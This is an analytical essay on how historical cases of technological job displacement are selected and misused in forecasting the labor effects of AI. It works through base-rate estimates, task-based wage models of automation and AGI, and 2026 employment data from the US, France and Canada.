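Schneider and Vipond examined how books and policy reports on automation use history, and repeatedly found the same story. In it, British inventors transformed the economy in the late 1700s after thousands of years of poverty. Goods became cheaper, some people lost their jobs, others found new ones, and most were much better off by the middle of the nineteenth century. The chapter telling this story usually follows the introduction and ends at that point, without discussing how long workers took to adapt.

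Policy reports contain even less history. A British commission on the future of work wrote in 2017 that the best guide to the future "is almost always the past", but covered the period since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. In 2019 the OECD called a large fall in employment unlikely, partly because past technological revolutions had raised employment on balance.

Schneider and Vipond think this debate overlooks three findings. The first is that some machines caused large and lasting job losses. The second is that workers resisted, sometimes successfully. Shipping containers threatened dockworkers' jobs by the 1970s, but strong unions in some countries held off layoffs for decades. The third is that old methods can survive for a long time. Water was still a major source of power for American factories at the end of the nineteenth century, decades into the age of steam.

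Only the finding about job losses is clearly bad news for workers. Resistance and slow adoption would both give people more time. They also make it harder to generalize from any single case, because the outcome depended on unions and governments as well as on the machine. A forecaster who applies the dockworkers' experience to an industry without unions would probably underestimate the disruption.

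The complaint still applies to writing about AI. In a September 2026 paper, Zeytoon-Nejad covers artisans, farmhands, factory workers and clerks in four sentences, then concludes that employment and living standards rose in the long run. The paper leaves open whether AI will follow the pattern. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (2026) states that new work "overwhelmingly surpassed" the jobs lost in the Industrial Revolution. Both are right about total employment over two centuries, but their conclusions would not have helped a spinner in 1800 decide what to do.

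Some of the disagreement among historians is about what "technological unemployment" means. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) stress short-term disruption and long-term benefits, and Schneider and Vipond dispute their doubts about lasting job loss. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, read all 153 articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals and found that most define it briefly and vaguely. Some economists mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, while others mean that workers in one occupation lost their jobs. The same finding can therefore confirm or refute a claim of technological unemployment, depending on the definition. Küsters and Schneider recommend that economists state a length of time and a scale whenever they use the term. That would resolve some of the dispute over the spinners, but not the factual question of whether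 their daughters found other work.

### Alarming versions of the same mistakes

Schneider and Vipond's own examples need the same care. Their 2023 review accurately reported that incumbent English bootmakers did not move from the old jobs to the new ones. A reader could easily conclude that thousands of craftsmen lost their work, but Vipond's later research showed that most of them never had to move.

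A July 2026 article in the business newsletter Momentum Asia makes several of these mistakes in support of a bleak forecast. It says the displaced spinners "simply vanished from the economic record" and treats this as evidence that new jobs did not absorb them. Missing records can't show that, and Schneider accepts that some of the spinners found other work.

The article also claims that the handloom weavers who escaped poverty were those who learned to run machines in the 1810s, and advises today's workers to move before the crisis. But British mills employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if every mill job had gone to a handloom weaver, about 21 out of 22 could not have got one.

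The article's comparison between farming and AI depends largely on the starting date. It dates the American move out of farming from 1790 and says the move took 200 years, so if AI moves workers in 20, the change will be ten times as fast. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) start in 1880, when 41 percent of American workers were in farming, and find that the share had fallen to 6 percent by 1960. Measured against those 80 years, a 20-year change would be four times as fast, which would still be a severe shock.

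### Nine cases as a sample

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely employment in an occupation is to hold up after a labor-saving machine arrives, and treats the cases in the table as a sample. A simple method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that the forecaster starts out knowing nothing about the true rate. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of cases from giving an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

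Popular accounts usually omit the spinners, which leaves nine cases. In the usual telling, employment held up for tellers, American mill weavers, bootmakers and radiologists, and for bookkeepers and accountants counted together. It did not hold up for handloom weavers, farm workers, operators or typists. With five successes in nine cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/11, or 55 percent, chance that employment will hold up in the next case.

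Over a longer window, the tellers, the American mill weavers, and the pair of bookkeepers and accountants change from successes to failures. The pair changes because the later loss of accountants was larger than the two occupations' combined gain by 2015. This change is the least certain of the three, because the figures come from different sources. The bootmakers remain a success, and so do the radiologists, though their longer window hasn't happened yet. The estimate falls to 3/11, or 27 percent.

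Shorter time windows shift the count the other way. Seven cases count as successes if handloom weavers are judged in 1820 and operators in 1940, when both groups were still larger than at the start, and the other cases are left as people usually tell them.

| Cases and windows | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cases, with handloom weavers judged in 1820 and operators in 1940 | 7 of 9 | 73% |
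| Nine cases as popularly told | 5 of 9 | 55% |
| Nine cases, longer windows | 2 of 9 | 27% |
| The same, with hand spinners added | 2 of 10 | 25% |
| Tellers and radiologists only, as popularly told | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Handloom weavers, operators and typists only, as popularly told | 0 of 3 | 20% |

With the same nine occupations, the estimate ranges from 27 to 73 percent depending on the time window. Choosing two or three favorable or unfavorable cases moves it about as far, even with the dates unchanged.

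Even a random sample of nine cases would be too small to estimate the true rate precisely. Under the assumptions behind the rule of succession, five successes in nine are compatible with a true rate from 26 to 81 percent (a 95 percent range). For two in nine, the range is 7 to 56 percent. The two ranges overlap a great deal, so even the large drop in the estimate, from 55 to 27 percent, is weak evidence about the true rate.

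More cases would narrow these ranges but wouldn't correct for how people choose the cases. If employment holds up in half of all occupations, and writers are three times as likely to retell a survival as a decline, three quarters of the stories in circulation will be survivals. A forecaster who collected 900 of these stories would put the survival rate at about 75 percent instead of 50, with a narrow range. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how much more likely a survival is to be retold, and nobody has measured that.

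The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and share the same chance of success. British handloom weavers and American mill weavers worked in the same trade, and the computer affected both typists and bookkeepers, so these cases are not independent. A machine that does one task for radiologists is also unlikely to have the same chance of sparing jobs as one that replaces nearly all hand spinning. These estimates therefore show how easily the answer changes, but none of them is a base rate.

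### Attempts to collect the cases systematically

Jayes and Schneider carried out the most thorough search for historical job displacement, a review that Jayes (2025) describes in *Like moths to a flame* as part of his doctoral thesis. They published their plan in advance, then searched four databases and 36 journals for research on technologies that employers had adopted before 1980. From 3,087 results they kept 114 sources, of which 71 contained usable figures and 43 contained only descriptions. Displacement was largest where a machine directly replaced manual or craft work, as with automatic bottle making, or took over routine tasks, as with telephone switching.

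Jayes and Schneider's review can't supply a base rate either, although fixing the search rules in advance keeps researchers from choosing the cases they prefer. They searched for displacement, so they were unlikely to find cases where a machine was introduced and nobody lost work. They also looked at gross displacement, meaning jobs lost without subtracting new ones, and included only sources in English, most of them about North America and Western Europe.

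Such a search could also miss good outcomes, like one described in another part of the thesis. Sweden built a major power line between 1909 and 1921, and Jayes and two colleagues compared people born in parishes along it with people born nearby. By 1930, those from the parishes with early electricity earned roughly 30 to 45 percent more. The gains were largest among people with low incomes, and the researchers found no sign of higher unemployment, though the data cover only about 30 percent of parishes.

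Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (*Technology and jobs*, 2022) avoided that problem by reviewing research on employment effects of any kind. They covered 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021 and found that new jobs appeared to more than offset the jobs lost, though blue-collar workers suffered. In their VoxEU summary, they were careful not to conclude that technology raises employment overall.

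The reassuring studies mostly cover developed countries since the 1980s. Deming and colleagues measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each period since 1880. They found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable stretch in nearly 150 years, while the decades from 1940 to 1970 were the most disruptive. At least for the United States, then, most of the reassuring evidence comes from an unusually calm period. The years a research literature covers can bias its conclusions even if no one intends it.

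Deming and colleagues count all workers, so nobody chooses the cases. But they must use broad groups of occupations to compare dates so far apart. As Deming explains in Forked Lightning, the 1880 census had no software engineers, and today's has no canalmen. Their measure also can't show why an occupation shrank or where its workers went.

*Technology and Labor Markets* comes closer to connecting machines with jobs. It compares occupations' exposure to new technology over almost two centuries with census employment. Over the twentieth century, technology raised demand for occupations with higher pay, more educated workers and a larger share of women. Someone who had studied only spinners, operators and typists would have expected the opposite for women. But the study measures demand for some occupations relative to others, so it doesn't show how likely any one occupation is to maintain its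 employment.

To estimate that chance, researchers would need to choose the occupations before looking at the outcomes. They could take every occupation in the 1900 census for which a labor-saving machine was already on sale, and record headcount and pay after 20, 40 and 60 years. Linked census records would let them follow many of the workers as well. They would have to include machines that nobody bought and occupations where little changed, because the chance must be calculated over all the cases, including those that make poor stories.

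## Which comparisons hold up for AI that can do most work

The most cited cases can't supply a base rate, because the rate depends on who picked the cases and when they stopped counting. To learn from them anyway, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to AI to predict its effects. Sorting the cases by mechanism, or how the machine displaced people, helps because a forecaster can often observe the mechanism before knowing the outcome.

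### Five reference classes

| Reference class | Past cases | What must be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that takes some tasks of a job | The cash machine, radiology software | People still do a necessary part of the job better or more cheaply than AI |
| A new process that removes the need for the job | Mobile banking, managers typing their own letters | Customers or managers can get the result without the worker |
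| A machine that replaces a whole input everywhere | The tractor and the farm horse | AI beats people at nearly everything they could do for pay, including the jobs they would move to |
| A general technology that spreads slowly | Electricity | AI pays off only after companies rebuild their work around it |
| Import competition | Chinese manufacturing after 2001 | Suppliers using AI can undersell established companies within a few years |

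A technology can move from one class to another. The tractor was first used for plowing and later replaced the horse. According to Oks, phones later removed the need for tellers whose jobs had survived the cash machine. Any classification of AI therefore applies to a particular date.

Horses are the only clear example of workers being replaced in every kind of work they did. Spinning machines replaced nearly all hand spinning, but the women who lost that work were still able to weed or sew, even if nobody nearby would pay them to do it.

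Electricity is the usual example of a technology that spread slowly. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole floor. The comparison holds for AI if companies gain much more from reorganizing, which takes years, than from giving their staff a chatbot.

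### The China shock

Economists have measured the effects of competition from Chinese factories better than those of most machines, though this competition is not a case of automation. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Acemoglu, Autor and three colleagues estimated that Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

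Research on Chinese import competition has a comparison group, which most of the historical cases lack. *The China Syndrome* (David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, 2013) compares local areas in the United States whose industries competed with Chinese goods to different degrees. It uses China's exports to other rich countries to predict Chinese exports to the United States, which helps to exclude changes that began in America.

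Even 2.4 million jobs was less than 2 percent of US employment, but the losses were concentrated in certain factory towns, and few people moved away. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, found that the hardest-hit places still had lower employment and income in 2019, nine years after the surge in imports leveled off. *Trade Adjustment* (2014), which they wrote with Jae Song, followed individual workers through Social Security records and found that those in exposed industries earned less over the following years, and that low-paid workers lost the most.

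The effect on national employment is less clear. *US Exports and Employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) found that growing US exports largely made up for the jobs lost to China between 1991 and 2007. But the new export jobs would have been little help to a furniture worker in North Carolina if they were in another state.

AI would resemble the China shock if new companies built around it took customers from established ones. An insurer might take ten years to reorganize its claims department, but its customers could switch to a cheaper rival in an afternoon. An employer's slow adoption protects its staff only if its competitors are slow too. The comparison is weaker on geography, because office workers tend to live in large cities with many kinds of employer.

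Factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports could look for work that didn't compete with imports, such as nursing or construction. Displaced farmhands and young women who might have become telephone operators also had other work to go to. These comparisons are all weaker for transformative AI because it could do much of that other work too.

### When automation raises wages

Economists study this problem with the task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed. It treats production as a list of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. When machines take over another task, the people who did it move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. But production also gets cheaper, so output grows, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people. Wages fall if the saving is small, as when a self-checkout machine costs almost as much as a cashier.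 New tasks for people can restore demand for labor.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can, whereas transformative AI can do most of them. They break work down into very small tasks and assume that new jobs only recombine these. A prompt engineer, for example, defines what she wants, writes a request, reads the result and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If Korinek and Suh are right, decades of new job titles don't show that people will always have new work, because AI that can do the small tasks can also do the new jobs.

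Their formulas show how misleading the early stages could be. Take an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labor, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If machines can do a share *a* of all tasks, then until that share reaches 10/11

output = 1 / (a²/10 + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
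|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

In the model, wages more than quadruple as machines take over the first 70 percent of tasks, then fall back to where they started over the next 20 to 30 percent. Once machines can do more than 10/11 of tasks, so few tasks need people that some workers compete directly with machines and are paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead. Data from only the first half of this process would consistently show automation raising pay.

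The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them. That raises the value of the work machines can't do. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly learns a large share of tasks but the rest are much harder, so wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

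With the paper's chosen numbers, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Above 18 percent a year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there. That limit equals the fastest rate at which capital can grow in the model, which is far faster than capital grows in any rich country today. If capital could grow by only 5 percent a year, the same formulas would put the limit at 5 percent. The thresholds are therefore illustrative, and automation could outpace investment at a much lower rate than 18 percent a year.

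Scarce land, minerals or energy would worsen the outlook for wages. When a tenth of all income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, because the scarcity holds back investment. AI that speeds up research improves the outlook, since better technology raises the return to every input, including labor. Average wages could also hide a wide gap between people whom AI can't yet match, a shrinking group whose pay keeps rising, and everyone else.

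### Wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more reassuring about the level of wages than about their share of income. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes it easier to argue rigorously about its effects.

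He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and doing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, the arts and customer support. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

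The cost of compute then caps everyone's pay. If AI needs $30 of compute to do an hour of a translator's work, no employer will pay a translator more than $30 an hour. In the model, this cap settles at a fixed level because Restrepo assumes that AI programs eventually stop getting more efficient. If they kept improving, the cap would keep falling.

Total income, meanwhile, grows with compute, so labor's share of it shrinks toward zero. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs at most about 10^18 operations per second, so eight billion people can together perform at most about 10^28. Computers might eventually reach 10^54. All current computers combined perform 10^21 by the same estimates, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which suggests that the limit is a long way off. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain for many jobs, so this comparison is a poor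 guide to when the limit will be reached.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce in the old way and earn their old wages. The proof starts from an economy with no compute, in which labor is the only scarce input. Real workers also use land and equipment belonging to other people, who might rent it to an AI company instead. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, though he expects AI to make many such resources more plentiful.

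His result is closer to Korinek and Suh's than it looks. In the table above, the wage under full automation is also no lower than the wage with no automation, but it is about a fifth of the peak. Workers today are somewhere between no automation and full automation, so whether the result is reassuring depends on the starting date of the comparison, as it does in many of the historical cases.

How abruptly wages change depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is instead the lack of a working program, employers adopt one as soon as it exists. In that case, pay can rise for years in an occupation that AI has mostly learned, because the last human task is valuable, then drop suddenly when AI learns that task too. Rising pay for radiologists is consistent with job security, but also with a sudden drop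 later.

### Reasons to expect work to last

Many economists doubt that AI will be able to do most work, or that it will happen soon. In their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), quoted in Chicago Booth Review, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person must do together. The part of a job that still needs a person becomes a bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, and keeps its value.

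This argument is good for the next few years but weaker for transformative AI. Korinek and Suh already assume that every task needs the others. In their model, the point at which workers lose their advantage over machines depends on the amount of capital per worker, not on how strongly tasks depend on each other. In an example with very strong dependence, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. Bottlenecks can make wages rise for longer and then fall further.

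People's preference for human workers could protect work permanently. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when AI could do everything. Restrepo is skeptical and asks whether parents would deny a sick child much better medical care because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medicine, but people pay to watch human athletes although machines are faster. The difficulty is the number of such jobs. If they employed one worker in twenty today, they would have to expand twentyfold to employ everyone.

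Slow adoption is the best-supported comparison. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French companies (Genre and Parpais, 2026), two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31 percent of the users had seen productivity gains. This resembles a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the old belts. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also calls adoption by companies modest and says that studies can't yet determine the total effect on jobs.

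In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives investment time to catch up, so workers could gain a good deal from a delay, though the loss of output would grow. But a delay doesn't change what AI can eventually do. Forecasters have been far too early before. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His mistake is a reason to doubt anyone's dates, including those in the 20-year and five-year scenarios.

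### What the labor market showed by late 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, based on payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.

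Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates accounting for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. Remote work may also contribute. Research described by Dobson (2026) in *Is it AI or is it remote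 work that's spiking youth unemployment?* suggests that it weakens the incentive to hire young people. However, the gap remains after controlling for remote work, and it has widened long after interest rates peaked. AI probably caused some of the gap, but the 19 percent is not an estimate of AI's effect.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That meant about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed group.

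Departures fell too, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. A company that hires only to replace people who leave will hire 23 percent fewer people when 23 percent fewer leave. Much of the fall in hiring could therefore come from people staying in their jobs, although they may be staying because AI has made other openings scarce. Total employment did not differ significantly between companies that use AI heavily and other companies.

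The Canadian evidence is weaker still. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI, but it could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in exposed occupations had more trouble finding work, while people with jobs lost or left them at about the same rate as elsewhere, but it measured that change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

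These results fit a tool that takes over some tasks, especially those employers used to give beginners. They don't look like the China shock, which closed factories and put experienced people out of work. But they can't rule out the more drastic classes, which can begin the same way. English bootmaking and American typing both lost their beginners early, and farmers cut the number of horses mainly by breeding fewer.

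Software may be the first occupation to change class. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though finishing tasks often is a looser standard than finishing them reliably. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

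Anthropic sells Claude and is not a typical employer. Its engineers also still direct and review the work, so even there AI remains a tool in the sense used here, though it has taken over most of what programmers used to spend their time on. It would become a new process that removes the need for the job if a sales manager could describe the program she wants and get a working one without asking an engineer.

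### Signs that would change the classification

The best sign that AI is changing from a tool into a new process is the share of requests it handles entirely without employees. If that share rises at insurers or law firms while the work per remaining employee stays the same, the job is becoming unnecessary. The gap that so far affects only young workers should then start to appear among experienced ones.

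An AI version of the China shock would appear as business failures and layoffs, concentrated in cities that depend on call centers or back offices, while new competitors with few staff gained customers. Average adoption rates among established companies would not show this.

Electricity is a good comparison as long as many companies use AI and few gain much from it. French companies expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, according to Genre and Parpais. If the share of companies reporting gains rose from 31 percent to 80 percent by 2029, the electricity timetable would be much too slow for AI. Employers' forecasts about jobs are less useful. The Banque de France (2026) reported from a survey of euro-area companies that manufacturing and service companies using AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth, but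 growing companies may invest more in everything, including AI.

The jobs that displaced workers move to would show whether AI was replacing labor everywhere. A displaced translator who becomes a teacher at similar pay is like the young women who found office work after dial telephones replaced operators. If former office workers of all ages crowded into care work and the trades, and pay there fell while output per person rose quickly, the farm horse would be a better comparison than any of the human cases. Unemployment might stay low throughout, because people who need an income take worse jobs. Anthropic chief Dario Amodei has warned of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years, but a forecaster who waited for that figure could miss the change.

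A temporary hiring slump would be a better explanation than displacement if the gap for young workers closed while companies kept expanding their use of AI. It would be even more reassuring if AI matched people at nearly every task in some occupation and employers were free to use it without human workers, but they kept hiring beginners at rising pay.
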